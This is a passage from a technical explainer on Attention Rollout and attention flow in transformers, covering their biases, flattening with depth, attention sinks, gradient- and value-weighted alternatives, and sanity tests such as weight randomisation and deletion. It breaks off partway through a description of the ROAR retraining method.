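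Some software also offers the maximum or minimum over heads, which can give quite different maps. Suppose one head's CLS row is (0.7, 0.3, 0) and another's is (0, 0.3, 0.7). The mean is (0.35, 0.3, 0.35), which is almost even. The maximum, (0.7, 0.3, 0.7), gives the most weight to tokens one and three, while the minimum, (0, 0.3, 0), keeps only the token that both heads attend to. The maximum and minimum rows don't sum to one, so they need rescaling before step 3. Otherwise, the balance between attention and the residual connection will differ from row to row.

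Another common option is to set the lowest attention weights to zero before multiplying the matrices. This makes the heatmap cleaner, but it removes weak paths whose combined contribution might be substantial. A caption should state the rule for combining heads and the share of weights discarded.

To study one head, Abnar and Zuidema multiply that head's matrix by the ordinary rollout of the layers below it. Following the same head number through every layer is wrong in principle, because each layer mixes its heads' outputs, so head 3 in one layer has no special connection to head 3 in the next. *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (Metzger, Siber and colleagues, 2022) gives the same warning, but reports that heads tended to keep their roles in practice and that single-head maps were often interpretable.

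### Which row to read

The right row is the one for the position whose vector the model uses for its output. This is the CLS row for a classifier with a CLS token, the masked position's row when BERT fills in a masked word, and the last row for a text generator.

Some models average all the final vectors instead, so the natural choice for them is the average of all the rows. In *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) used such a model to predict a person's age from metabolic measurements, with one token per measurement. They scored each measurement by the sum of its column in *R*, which is the column's average multiplied by the number of tokens.

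They also proved that the choice of row matters little when all the rows are similar. If κ is the largest total-variation distance between any two rows (half the sum of the absolute differences between their entries), then the absolute differences between any row and the average row sum to less than 2κ. In their trained models, κ fell with depth. Before interpreting a map, it helps to compare the CLS row with the average row. If they are nearly the same, the map shows where attention goes in general and contains almost nothing specific to the CLS token.

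### Text generators and the first token

Abnar and Zuidema tested only models in which every token can attend to every other. They warned that in text generators, where a mask hides later tokens from earlier ones, rollout would be biased towards the start of the text.

A two-token example shows why. The first token can attend only to itself, so its row is always (1, 0). Suppose the second token attends to both equally in each of 12 layers, so its row is (0.5, 0.5). The second token never favors the first, but weight that reaches the first position can never leave it. Without a residual term, the last row of the product gives the first token 99.98% of the weight. With the standard equal weighting of attention and residual, it still gets 97%. If attention gets a weight of 0.1 and the residual 0.9, the first token's share is 46%.

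*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved that this happens in general. If the model's weights stay within certain bounds, the product of masked attention matrices without residual connections converges on the first token as layers are added, regardless of the text's meaning. Letting each token see only a fixed number of earlier ones slows the convergence but does not prevent it. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) showed that, under similar conditions, any fixed positive weight on attention eventually leads to the same result, so the standard ½ only delays the collapse.

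Herasimchyk and colleagues instead measure the weight on attention in each layer from the lengths of the vectors involved:

λ = (‖new‖ + ‖attention output‖ − ‖old‖) / (2‖new‖)

Here "old" and "new" are the token vectors before and after the layer adds its attention output, and ‖·‖ is the length of all the tokens' vectors taken together. If the old vectors have length 10, the attention output has length 2 and the new vectors have length 10.5, then λ is 2.5/21, or about 0.12.

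They tested this on ten language models with 3 billion to 176 billion parameters and three collections of text. For each combination, they compared the last row of the rollout with the average size of the gradient at each position. The distance between the two profiles runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means moving all the weight from one end of the text to the other. It averaged 0.62 with no residual term, 0.60 with the fixed ½ and 0.09 with the measured weights. Blanking out tokens instead of using gradients gave much the same result. The improvement is large, but the test compares positions averaged over many texts, and for some of the models they removed the words' influence from the attention matrices. The test therefore does not show whether rollout finds the right words in a particular prompt.

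For these models, Abnar and Zuidema suggest normalising by the receptive field, the positions each token can attend to, but they do not give a formula. One way is to run rollout a second time with each attention row spread evenly over the positions it is allowed to use, then divide the real scores by the scores from this second run. In the two-token example, both tokens would then score 1, as they should when no layer prefers either.

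### Attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema proposed a second method, attention flow, which uses the same graph of positions and layers and the same residual term. It treats each weight as a capacity instead of a proportion. A token's score is the maximum flow between the token and the chosen vector, which is the most that can pass between them without exceeding any edge's capacity. A path can carry only as much as its lowest-capacity edge allows, and paths that share an edge must share its capacity.

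In the two-layer example, no two paths to the same token share an edge, so the maximum flow is the sum of the smallest edge weight on each path. For token three, this is 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.3 = 0.45. Tokens one and two score 0.80 and 0.35. The scores add up to 1.6 because each is calculated separately, with the whole network available. Token three scores 1.3 times as much as token two, compared with 1.4 times in rollout. Abnar and Zuidema also found that flow spreads weight more evenly than rollout over the most attended tokens.

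Solving for all the tokens at once can give more than one best solution. Suppose the output can draw at most 0.5 from an intermediate position, which can draw up to 0.5 from each of two input tokens. The maximum total is 0.5, and any split between the tokens achieves it. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025), in *Generalized Attention Flow*, found that such ties are frequent in practice, so a map can depend on which solution the software returns. They add a small penalty that grows as any edge approaches its limits, which leaves exactly one best solution. Metzger and colleagues avoid the tie by computing a separate maximum flow for each token, as in the worked example. Both tokens here would then score 0.5.

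Flow also needs a correction for text generators. Metzger and colleagues require every token to get the same score when all the allowed attention weights are equal, but the token's position cancels out of their published divisor, so dividing by it can't change how the tokens rank for a given prediction. Counting edges shows that, in a model with at least two layers and a text of *N* tokens, token *m* can send *c*·(*N* − *m* + 1) to the last position if every edge has capacity *c*. Dividing each token's flow by *N* − *m* + 1 therefore gives them all the same score in that case.

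The main drawback of flow is the amount of computation it needs, which Abnar and Zuidema put at the order of *d*²·*n*⁴, the square of rollout's *d*·*n*². For the ViT with 197 tokens, that is about 217 billion for flow and 470,000 for rollout. Faster algorithms now exist, and Azarkhalili and Libbrecht report practical running times similar to those of other explanation methods, but they name long inputs as their method's main limitation. Metzger and colleagues suggest shrinking the graph by skipping layers, averaging neighbouring ones or grouping tokens.

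### The original experiments

Abnar and Zuidema's main test used their verb-number model, which has six layers of eight heads and an accuracy of 96%. For each of 2,000 test sentences, they replaced the tokens one at a time with a placeholder for an unknown word and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. They then computed the rank correlation between these changes and the weights in the CLS row, and did the same with input gradients. The averages were:

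| Compared with | Raw attention, layer 1 | Raw attention, layer 6 | Rollout, layer 6 | Flow, layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word deletion | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Gradients | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

Rollout clearly improved on the last layer's raw attention, especially for word deletion. But the first layer's raw attention did almost as well as rollout on both measures, without multiplying attention matrices across layers. In this small model, the CLS token seems to have attended to the important words already in the first layer.

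Rollout through the first layer alone had a correlation of only 0.32 with word deletion, compared with 0.69 for raw attention. But at that layer, rollout only halves the CLS row and adds ½ to the CLS token's own entry, which leaves the order of the words unchanged. The drop can only come from the CLS token moving up the ranking. Anyone who reports such a correlation should therefore say whether it includes the CLS token.

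The results on pretrained models were weaker. One test used DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews. At the last layer, the correlation with gradients was 0.13 for rollout, 0.14 for flow and 0.09 for raw attention. The test used only 100 samples, but all three values are close to zero. Abnar and Zuidema also looked at two sentences in which BERT had to fill in "his" or "her". Flow pointed to the person who matched the model's choice in both sentences, while rollout did so in one.

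Azarkhalili and Libbrecht later ran a removal test on models for five text datasets, masking the top-ranked 10% to 90% of tokens and measuring the average fall in the predicted label's probability. Rollout did worse than raw attention on four of the five. The largest gap was on Yelp reviews, where the probability fell by 0.26 with rollout's ranking and 0.38 with raw attention's. Their version of attention flow, which has no residual term, beat rollout on every dataset except IMDB film reviews.

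## What Attention Rollout leaves out

Attention Rollout uses only a model's attention weights. It leaves out the information that attention carries from each token and all later processing of that information.

### Four patches and two logits

Suppose a one-layer classifier divides a picture into four patches. The CLS token's vector starts at zero and has two coordinates, which serve directly as the logits for cat and dog. Each patch adds its value vector multiplied by its attention weight:

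| Patch | Attention weight | Value vector | Added to cat logit | Added to dog logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | (20, 0) | +2 | 0 |
| B | 0.6 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.2 | (−5, 0) | −1 | 0 |
| D | 0.1 | (0, 5) | 0 | +0.5 |

The cat logit is 1 and the dog logit is 0.5, so the model predicts "cat". Rollout ranks B first, although B adds nothing because its value vector is zero. It ranks C second, although C counts against the prediction. Patch A, the only one that supports "cat", ties for last place with D.

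Rollout gives the same map for "dog" as for any other class, because it stops at the CLS token's vector and never uses the weights that turn this vector into logits. It produces a single map for all 1,000 classes of an ImageNet classifier, or for all possible next tokens of a text generator. Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *ATMAN*, blame this lack of specificity in particular for rollout's tendency to highlight irrelevant tokens. They tried rollout on generative models and left it out of their benchmarks.

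A map that ignores the class can still be useful when a picture contains only one thing to classify. Kibria and Lafond (2026), in *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification*, use rollout on photographs of birds for this reason, alongside a class-specific method. A rollout map can help show whether attention goes to the bird or the background, but not which markings made the model choose one species over another.

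Patch B does affect the output, because attention weights sum to one and any weight on B reduces the weight on the other patches. If B were absent and the others kept their proportions, their weights would rise 2.5-fold and the cat logit would be 2.5. Rollout misses this effect because it takes the attention pattern as given and leaves out the queries and keys that produced it.

Suppose the MLP that comes next outputs the negative of the second coordinate whenever that coordinate is positive. The residual connection adds this output to the CLS token's vector, which removes everything that came from patch D and lowers the dog logit from 0.5 to 0. Rollout still gives D the same score. An MLP can't move information between patches, but it can amplify, reverse or delete information that attention has already moved.

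Attention Rollout does not account for normalisation, which changes how much each vector contributes to an average. If two patches with the vectors (10, 0) and (0, 1) receive equal attention, the first contributes ten times as much as the second to a plain average. If the model first rescales both vectors to the same length, they contribute equally, but the rollout weights stay the same.

### Why rollout flattens with depth

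In rollout, each layer replaces a position's row with a weighted average of the rows from the layer below. Repeated averaging makes the rows more alike, so in a deep model every position can end up with nearly the same map.

Biccari and colleagues measure this with the Dobrushin coefficient, called κ in the previous section. It is the share of the weight that would have to move to turn one row of a matrix into another, measured for the two rows that differ most. It is 0 when all rows are identical and 1 when two rows have no weight in common.

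They show that the coefficient of a rollout over *L* layers has an upper limit:

κ(*R*) ≤ ½(1 + κ(*A*₁)) · ½(1 + κ(*A*₂)) ⋯ ½(1 + κ(*A*_L))

Suppose there are two tokens, and in every layer each attends to itself with weight 0.9 and to the other with weight 0.1. Then κ(*A*) is 0.8, and each layer multiplies the difference between the rows of the rollout matrix by 0.9. After 24 layers, the rollout matrix has a κ of 0.08 and rows (0.54, 0.46) and (0.46, 0.54), even though no single layer mixed the tokens much.

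The limit doesn't prove that every deep model's rollout flattens, because attention rows could become more distinct from layer to layer. Biccari and colleagues therefore measured κ in their age-prediction models. It fell from 0.17 with three layers to 0.00076 with 11 and 0.0000015 with 20, but the models predicted age about equally well at every depth.

The ½ in the rollout formula strongly affects these numbers. If all the attention rows in each layer were identical, only the identity matrix would distinguish one position from another, and κ would halve with every layer. That would give 0.125, 0.00049 and 0.00000095 for the three depths. The measured values are all less than twice these. Most of the difference between rows in these models therefore came from the identity term, which rollout halves at every layer by construction.

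"Flat" here means that all positions have the same row, whether or not that row spreads its weight evenly. Biccari and colleagues point out that κ is 0 when every row spreads its weight evenly, and also when every row puts all its weight on the first token. So a rollout map can have bright spots and still be the same for every position.

Rola measured the coefficient in DINOv2, a family of vision transformers trained without labels, averaging the rollouts of 512 images. The figures compare image patches with one another and leave out the CLS and register tokens. Averaging over images can lower κ, but Rola also computed the upper limit for each image separately, and the last column gives its mean:

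| Model | Layers | κ of the averaged rollout | Mean upper limit for single images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 small | 12 | 0.093 | 0.44 |
| DINOv2 base | 12 | 0.075 | 0.36 |
| DINOv2 large | 24 | 0.0022 | 0.065 |

In the large model's averaged rollout, any two patches' rows differ by at most 0.22% of their weight. If attention mixed the patches the way rollout assumes, they would all have nearly the same representation by the last layer. But published results show that the model's patch vectors support tasks such as segmentation and depth estimation, which need a separate answer for each part of the picture. Rola did not measure the differences between the patch vectors directly, but these tasks would be impossible if the patches were interchangeable, so the flattening comes from rollout rather than the model.

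Rollout can give two tokens identical rows even when their vectors still differ. For example, two tokens might have the one-number vectors 1 and 0 and attend only to each other. Rollout gives both of them the row (½, ½), so κ falls to 0 after a single layer. But if the model's value step halves each number, the residual connection produces 1 + 0 = 1 for the first token and 0 + ½ = ½ for the second.

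Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) proved in *Attention is not all you need* that, with suitably bounded weights, stacked attention layers without residual connections or MLPs make all the token vectors converge extremely fast. They also found that residual connections did the most to prevent this, MLPs slowed it down, and normalisation made no difference. Rollout leaves out the MLPs and gives the residual connection a fixed weight that may be far too low.

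Multiplying fewer matrices can limit the flattening. *Token-Oriented Semantic Communication with Pretrained Vision Transformers* (2026) applies rollout to a selected range of layers in a small vision transformer. The resulting map estimated the patches' relevance better than full rollout or the last layer's attention. But a map from a middle range of layers no longer traces information from the input to the output, and the choice of range is one more setting to report.

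### Sinks, registers and early tokens

An attention sink is a token that receives far more attention than its content seems to justify. Rola cites a finding by Clark and colleagues (2019) that over half of BERT's attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to the marker that separates two pieces of text. Softmax is partly responsible because it makes each row of attention weights sum to one and can't set any weight to exactly zero, so a head must assign all its weight even when no token is useful to it. Wu and colleagues cite experiments in which replacing softmax with ReLU, which can set weights to zero, weakened the sinks.

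Patch B in the first example is an extreme sink because it takes most of the attention and contributes nothing. Rollout treats weight on a sink like any other weight, so the sink can become the brightest part of the map.

In images, this problem can be mistaken for a meaningful result. Rola describes work by Darcet and colleagues (2024), who found that vision transformers repurpose a few patch tokens to store information about the whole image. If one of these patches shows sky, a bright spot there may have nothing to do with the sky. They added register tokens, which are extra learned vectors that don't correspond to any patch, to hold this information instead.

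Registers, like the CLS token, have columns in the rollout matrix but no position in the image. If the CLS row puts 0.5 of its weight on registers, a heatmap of the patches shows at most the other half, and rescaling the colours hides the missing weight. The caption should therefore state how much weight the map leaves out. The registers must stay in the matrices during the multiplication, because they pass on information collected from patches in earlier layers.

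They are not interchangeable either. In each DINOv2 model, a register or the CLS token caused the largest difference between rows at about half of the layers, and it was usually the same register. Excluding that token from the comparison lowered a layer's κ by up to 0.16.

In text generators, the sink is usually at the start of the text. According to *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025), many studies have found very high attention on early positions even when their words are irrelevant. The causal mask, which hides later tokens from earlier ones, adds to the problem, as the previous section showed. Some models let every token see a fixed group of opening tokens. Wu and colleagues proved that, without residual connections, the weight in such a model converges on the whole group instead of on the first token.

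The causal mask also makes κ a poor measure of flattening. Because the first token's row is always (1, 0, 0, …), κ largely reflects how little some later token attends to the first few positions. For this reason, Rola tested only models without a causal mask.

However, some of the weight on early tokens reflects real influence. Herasimchyk and colleagues describe how, in the rollout of a text generator, the mask shifts weight towards the start, while strong residual connections and position encodings that favour nearby tokens shift it towards the end. When they measured influence with gradients, they often found a U-shaped curve, with more influence at both ends of the text than in the middle. A correction that gives every position the same average score would therefore also remove a real difference between positions.

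They also proved that weight need not collapse onto the first token, even in an infinitely deep model. Later tokens keep some of the weight if attention's share of each layer shrinks fast enough with depth for the sum of these shares to stay finite. Rollout does not meet this condition because it fixes the share at ½ in every layer.

### Models that do not fit the recipe

Rollout doesn't work on every transformer, because it needs one square attention matrix per layer, the same set of tokens in every layer, and a row to read at the end.

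Swin, a vision transformer, computes attention only within small windows of patches. Setting the attention between windows to zero would give a full matrix, but Swin also merges neighbouring patches as it gets deeper, so the matrices from different stages have different sizes and cannot be multiplied without extra matrices that record the merging. Swin also has no CLS token. Jia and colleagues applied rollout to a ViT but not to the Swin model in the same study. Rollout is easier to apply to a text generator with a sliding window because the number of tokens stays the same, and Wu and colleagues analyse the product of its matrices in the usual way.

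Linear attention avoids computing the attention matrix by combining the keys with the values first, which saves a lot of time on long inputs. One can often reconstruct the weights afterwards, but this requires the computation that the method was designed to avoid. In some variants, the reconstructed weights can also be negative or fail to sum to one, so their product can't be read as a set of proportions.

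Attention Rollout can be applied to a classifier that averages its final vectors instead of using a CLS token, as the previous section showed. But a segmentation model produces a separate output for each location, so no single row of the rollout matrix represents the whole picture, and the user has to choose a location to explain.

### Is attention an explanation?

Before rollout existed, researchers were already arguing about whether attention weights explain predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied text models that were mostly recurrent networks with one attention layer on top. They reasoned that if the weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction. In their experiments, the weights generally correlated only weakly with gradients and with the effect of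 deleting words. For many inputs, they also found very different weights that left the prediction almost unchanged, so a heatmap of the original weights could not be the only explanation for that prediction.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights separately for each input, independently of the network that computes them, so no trained model was known to produce the alternative weights. They also argued that a prediction can have more than one valid explanation, so finding another set of weights doesn't rule out the first as an explanation.

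Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed tests that treat the model as a whole. One replaces the attention weights with equal ones. This hardly hurt accuracy on some datasets, so attention mattered little there. Another trains a complete model to make the same predictions with different attention weights. This worked to some extent, but when they gave the resulting weights to a simpler model that read each word separately, these helped it less than the original weights did. The original weights therefore contained information about which words mattered. They concluded that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what one means by explanation, and that researchers should test it for each model and task.

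In the age-prediction models of Biccari and colleagues, rollout's ranking of measurements also agreed only weakly with the ranking from a method that averages gradients, so the two are not interchangeable. Across all 72 measurements, the rankings had almost no correlation, though on average they shared between half and 78% of their top six, depending on depth.

Different attention weights can produce the same output but different rollout scores, because rollout is computed from the weights. If two tokens have identical value vectors, swapping their attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1 leaves the output unchanged but reverses their order in rollout. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection applies here too. In a trained transformer, the same token vectors determine both the attention pattern and the values, so the model may never produce an alternative pattern that would give the same output.

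Rollout has one advantage over the weights in that dispute. In a recurrent network, information passes between words before attention is applied, so a word with a low weight can still have shaped its neighbours' vectors. But in a standard transformer, information moves between positions only through attention. Jia and colleagues therefore regard rollout as a closer reading of the model's routing than a gradient-based map. Their argument reasonably supports using rollout to describe possible routes, but it doesn't establish that the information that travelled along them affected the answer.

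Wiegreffe and Pinter also wanted researchers to check how much attention varies between training runs that differ only in their random seed. Biccari and colleagues did a similar check for rollout and found that the rankings from three runs had average correlations of roughly 0.65 to 0.80, lower than those of the gradient-based method. A single model's ranking therefore partly reflects chance in its training, which matters to anyone drawing conclusions about the data from it.

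### Weighting attention by what it carries

The most direct fix is to include the value vectors. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020), Kobayashi and colleagues multiply each token's transformed value vector by its attention weight to get the vector the token adds, then use that vector's length in place of the weight. They found that BERT's separator token gets a lot of attention but adds only short vectors, so it contributes much less than its weights suggest.

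Applied to the four patches, this repair moves B from first place to last. The table also shows the scores from gradient weighting, the next repair:

| Score | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Length of the added vector | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Weight × gradient for "cat", negative gradients dropped | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight × gradient for "dog", negative gradients dropped | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

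A vector's length has no sign and does not depend on the class, so patch C still ranks second as evidence for "cat". Two long vectors that point in opposite directions both score highly, even if they cancel out. ALTI, a method by Ferrando and colleagues (2022), reduces this problem by comparing each added vector with the layer's total output. A vector that points away from the total gets little or no credit. Herasimchyk and colleagues use a similar measure for the language models whose position encoding they could not separate from the content.

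After either correction, you can rescale each row to sum to one and multiply the layers together as before. The result takes the values into account but still leaves out the MLPs.

### Weighting attention by gradients

Chefer, Gur and Wolf proposed two methods in 2021 that make the map depend on the class. Cui, Fan and Chen (2026), in *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient*, describe both. The first combines gradients with layer-wise relevance propagation. The second is simpler and replaces each layer's rollout matrix with

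*I* + average over heads of (*A* ⊙ max(∇*A*, 0))

Here ∇*A* is the gradient of the chosen logit with respect to each attention weight, and ⊙ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry. The rest of the procedure is the same as in rollout.

The gradient of the logit with respect to an attention weight accounts for several things Attention Rollout leaves out. Increasing the weight adds more of the corresponding token's value vector, and the gradient measures how much this would raise the logit after passing through the rest of the network, including the later MLPs. In the four-patch example, the gradient of the cat logit with respect to A's weight is 20. Multiplying by the weight of 0.1 gives 2, which is A's contribution to the logit. The map for "dog" gives all its weight to patch D.

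Dropping the negative gradients removes patch C entirely, although it was evidence against "cat". Cui and colleagues tried keeping the signs. In photographs of two different animals, the signed map was positive on the animal whose class they were explaining, negative on the other, and less noisy in the background. The version without negative gradients often gave some positive weight to both animals. But for photographs of a single animal, the signed map missed parts of it. Cui and colleagues suggest that all 1,000 classes then depend on the same region, so there is no clear direction for attention to shift. Adding a second class for comparison improved these maps.

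They also tried absolute gradients, which made the map nearly the same for every class and removed the main benefit of using gradients. These observations all rest on example images, but they agree with the effect of taking absolute values in an ordinary gradient map.

Like a plain gradient map, a gradient-weighted one can miss a feature when the score has saturated. The method also depends on the scale of the logits. Let *B*₁ and *B*₂ be the gradient-weighted matrices of two layers. Multiplying every logit by a constant *c* turns the product of the layers into

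(*I* + *cB*₂)(*I* + *cB*₁) = *I* + *c*(*B*₁ + *B*₂) + *c*²*B*₂*B*₁

A larger *c* gives more influence to paths that pass through attention in both layers, so the ranking of the patches can change even though the ranking of the classes does not.

*There is More to Attention* (2025) filters out seemingly uninformative attention in each head before applying rollout. Its class-specific version also weights the attention by gradients. Filtering alone makes the map cleaner but still doesn't show whether a token raises or lowers a score, or for which class.

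Computing gradients also takes memory. In tests on a single 80 GB graphics card, Deiseroth and colleagues found that Chefer and colleagues' method used more than twice as much memory as a plain forward pass and failed on the larger models and longer inputs. Their alternative, AtMan, reduces the attention scores of one token throughout the network and measures how much worse the model predicts the target. For a model that continued "Ben likes to eat burgers and" with "fries", suppressing "burgers" had the largest effect. AtMan explains a specific target without a backward pass, but it needs one forward pass for every token tested.

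### Following relevance through the whole layer

AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, extends layer-wise relevance propagation to transformers. It uses a rule for each kind of operation to pass relevance back through the model, rather than multiplying attention matrices as Attention Rollout does.

At the attention step, AttnLRP first divides the relevance among the tokens according to what each added to the output. In the four-patch example, the shares for "cat" are 2, 0, −1 and 0. Half of each share then goes to the token's value vector, and the other half goes to the attention weight and continues through softmax to the queries and keys. AttnLRP can therefore credit a token for influencing how much attention another token receives, which neither rollout nor value weighting can do.

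In AttnLRP, linear steps, including those in the MLP, divide relevance among their inputs in proportion to what each contributed, and normalisation steps pass relevance on unchanged. The scores keep their signs and depend on the chosen output, and one backward pass produces them for all tokens. AttnLRP therefore accounts for every part of the layer that rollout omits, but its treatment of each part depends on a choice of rule. For example, the equal split between attention weight and value vector has a mathematical justification, but another rule could divide the same logit differently.

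## Testing whether a map reflects the model

A relevance map can't be checked against a known correct answer, because nobody can look up which pixels a trained network relied on. The available tests instead check what should happen if the map reflects the model. The map should change when the model changes, and removing the parts it ranks highest should affect the output more than removing other parts. A map can pass one of these tests and fail another.

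### Randomising the weights

Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test that erases what a network has learned, starting from the output:

1. Compute the map for the trained network.
2. Replace the top layer's weights with random ones and compute the map again for the same image and class.
3. Continue downwards, one layer or block at a time, until the whole network is random.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

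"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" progressively randomised the weights of Inception v3 in 17 steps, starting at the output layer, and did the same to smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. A second version of the test randomised one layer at a time and left the rest trained, to find out which layers a map depends on.

A map fails if it looks nearly the same for an untrained network, because it then can't show what the trained one learned. Passing shows only that the map depends on the learned weights in some way, which can also be true of a wrong map.

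The result depends on the measure of similarity, and Adebayo and colleagues used four. Two were Spearman rank correlations, which compare how two maps rank the pixels, one using signed values and the other absolute values. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares local patterns of brightness and contrast. The fourth correlates the maps' histograms of gradients, which summarise the edge directions in each part of a picture.

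The vanilla gradient passed the test, but guided backpropagation failed on every network and dataset, no matter which layers were randomized. Mucsányi and colleagues report that SmoothGrad's map also changed strongly and passed, although it ended up as a noisy drawing of edges rather than pure noise.

A gradient map can show the edges in a picture even if the network is untrained. Adebayo and colleagues show this with a network that applies one 3 × 3 filter to a picture, passes the results through ReLUs and adds them up. The gradient of the output with respect to a pixel depends on which of the nine ReLUs around it are on. In a flat area this pattern is the same everywhere, so the gradient is constant. At an edge the pattern changes, so the edge shows up in the map even if the filter's weights are random.

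With gradient × input, the outline of a bird stayed visible in the map after several blocks of Inception were randomized. The rank correlation with the original map also stayed high when computed on absolute values, but with signed values it dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

If 80% of a picture's pixels are zero, multiplying the picture by two unrelated sets of random slopes gives two maps that are zero at those same pixels. Both maps therefore rank those pixels last by absolute value, which gives a rank correlation of about 0.98. With signed values the correlation is about 0, because the remaining pixels are positive or negative at random.

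In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (2021), Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues measured how much of this similarity comes from the multiplication. They computed Integrated Gradients on Inception with and without multiplying by the difference between input and baseline. Without the multiplication, the SSIM between the original and randomised maps was roughly half as high. On a BERT sentiment classifier, randomisation changed both versions so much that their typical similarity to the original was near zero. The researchers suggest this is because a word's score is a sum over its embedding values, in which positive and negative products cancel. They advise users to compare their maps with and without the multiplier.

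### Shuffling the labels

Adebayo and colleagues' other test randomises the data. They shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it got more than 95% of the training examples right. Such a network has memorised its examples and does no better than chance on new ones. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels, using the same test images.

A map that stays the same when the model is trained on shuffled labels can't explain anything about the relationship between the images and their labels. The gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially. The guided backpropagation map also changed, but still gave positive relevance to most of a digit. In the gradient × input and Integrated Gradients maps, many signs flipped but the digit remained easy to see, so an analyst shown only the map from the model trained on shuffled labels could have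 mistaken it for a legitimate one.

Unlike randomising weights, this test needs a full training run. But it compares two trained networks, so a map can't pass merely because random weights have an unusual scale.

### What can fool a randomisation test

An unsuitable similarity measure can make unrelated maps look alike. Two maps with independent random values between 0.9 and 1.1 have a cosine similarity of 0.997 because all their values are close to 1. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) found that, after full randomisation, the map built into its vision transformer still had a cosine similarity of 0.963 to the original. But the two maps' patch rankings were negatively correlated, and the maps shared only 10.9% of their top tenth of patches, close to the 10% expected by chance.

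*Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) points out that low-resolution maps, such as those of Grad-CAM, change less under randomisation because they have little detail to lose. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) argues more generally that a method can fail a randomisation test for reasons other than ignoring the model's parameters.

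A map can also fail to show a change in the network. *Playing the network backward* (2026) traced the paths through a network that its maps summarise. These paths changed from the first randomised layer onwards, but some of the maps kept part of their structure when the whole network was random. On VGG-16, one form of layer-wise relevance propagation still had a rank correlation of 0.34 with the original map.

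Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object to the images used in sanity checks. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so a map for a random network may well highlight it, as should a correct map for a trained network. The two maps then agree because of the task, regardless of the method. Yona and Greenfeld suspect the same problem with ImageNet, where the labelled object is often alone and in the centre.

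They therefore built tasks in which a correct map must differ from a random network's map. In one, each picture paired a photograph from one group of five classes with a photograph from another, for example an espresso and a baboon, and only the first group determined the label. They fine-tuned an 18-layer ResNet to an accuracy of about 77%. In their examples, its maps highlighted only the espresso, while a random network's maps highlighted both halves. Both the vanilla gradient and guided backpropagation gave this result.

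The evidence is only example pictures, without similarity scores, but it shows that guided backpropagation can depend on what a network has learned. Both methods therefore pass on these tasks, and Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to choose between them. Even so, if a map fails on a user's own data because a random network gives the same picture, the picture may be correct, but it is no evidence that training taught the network to use what it highlights.

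Training history also affects the result. In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) compared 11 image models and found that pretraining made maps depend more on the learned weights but did not consistently make them fall inside the regions that people had marked as relevant. A map that depends on the weights may therefore still miss the object.

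### Attention Rollout and randomisation

There seems to be no published randomisation test of plain Attention Rollout. The closest results are for related methods. *qZACH-ViT* tested a gradient-weighted rollout and found that its cosine similarity stayed close to 1 under randomisation, although its ranking of the patches got worse. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) randomised the attention layers of a small vision transformer and reports that its own attention maps degraded severely.

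Plain rollout uses only the attention weights, so randomising the weights that produce the logits, or the last layer's value vectors and MLP, can't change its map. The first steps of the test therefore leave the map unchanged.

Randomising the queries and keys should change the map. A newly initialised transformer usually spreads its attention almost evenly, so the final map would be nearly flat. A flat map has a high cosine similarity to any smooth map, so the test should compare only the ranking of the patches.

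### Deletion and insertion

Removal tests measure whether the highlighted parts matter to the output. In a deletion test, you remove parts of the input, starting with those the map scores highest, and record the model's confidence after each step. If the map is faithful, confidence should fall quickly, so the area under the confidence curve should be small. An insertion test starts from an empty input and restores the parts in the same order, so a faithful map should give a large area.

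Suppose a picture has four patches and the model's confidence in its label is 0.9. If removing the patches in the map's order lowers this to 0.3, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1, the area under the confidence curve is 0.29. If a random order gives 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the area is 0.55, so the map did better than chance. Abnar and Zuidema compared rollout with word-deletion scores, which come from a simpler version of this test.

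The main objection is that an image with parts removed is unlike anything the model was trained on. Confidence may fall because the model has lost important information, or because it can't process grey squares properly. To measure how large this second effect can be, Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 dropped from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new ResNet-50 trained on photographs altered this way reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed for the label was still there, but the first network couldn't use it.

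Removing features without retraining the model can make a useless map look good. Hooker and colleagues used a toy dataset with 16 features, only four of them informative, and ranked the 12 useless features first, the worst ranking possible. Accuracy still fell quickly as they removed features from the trained model. When they retrained the model after each removal, accuracy held until they had removed all 12 useless features, 75% of the total, and began removing informative ones.

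### Removing and retraining

Their solution, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), makes damaged inputs normal for the model:

1. Compute a map for every training and test image.
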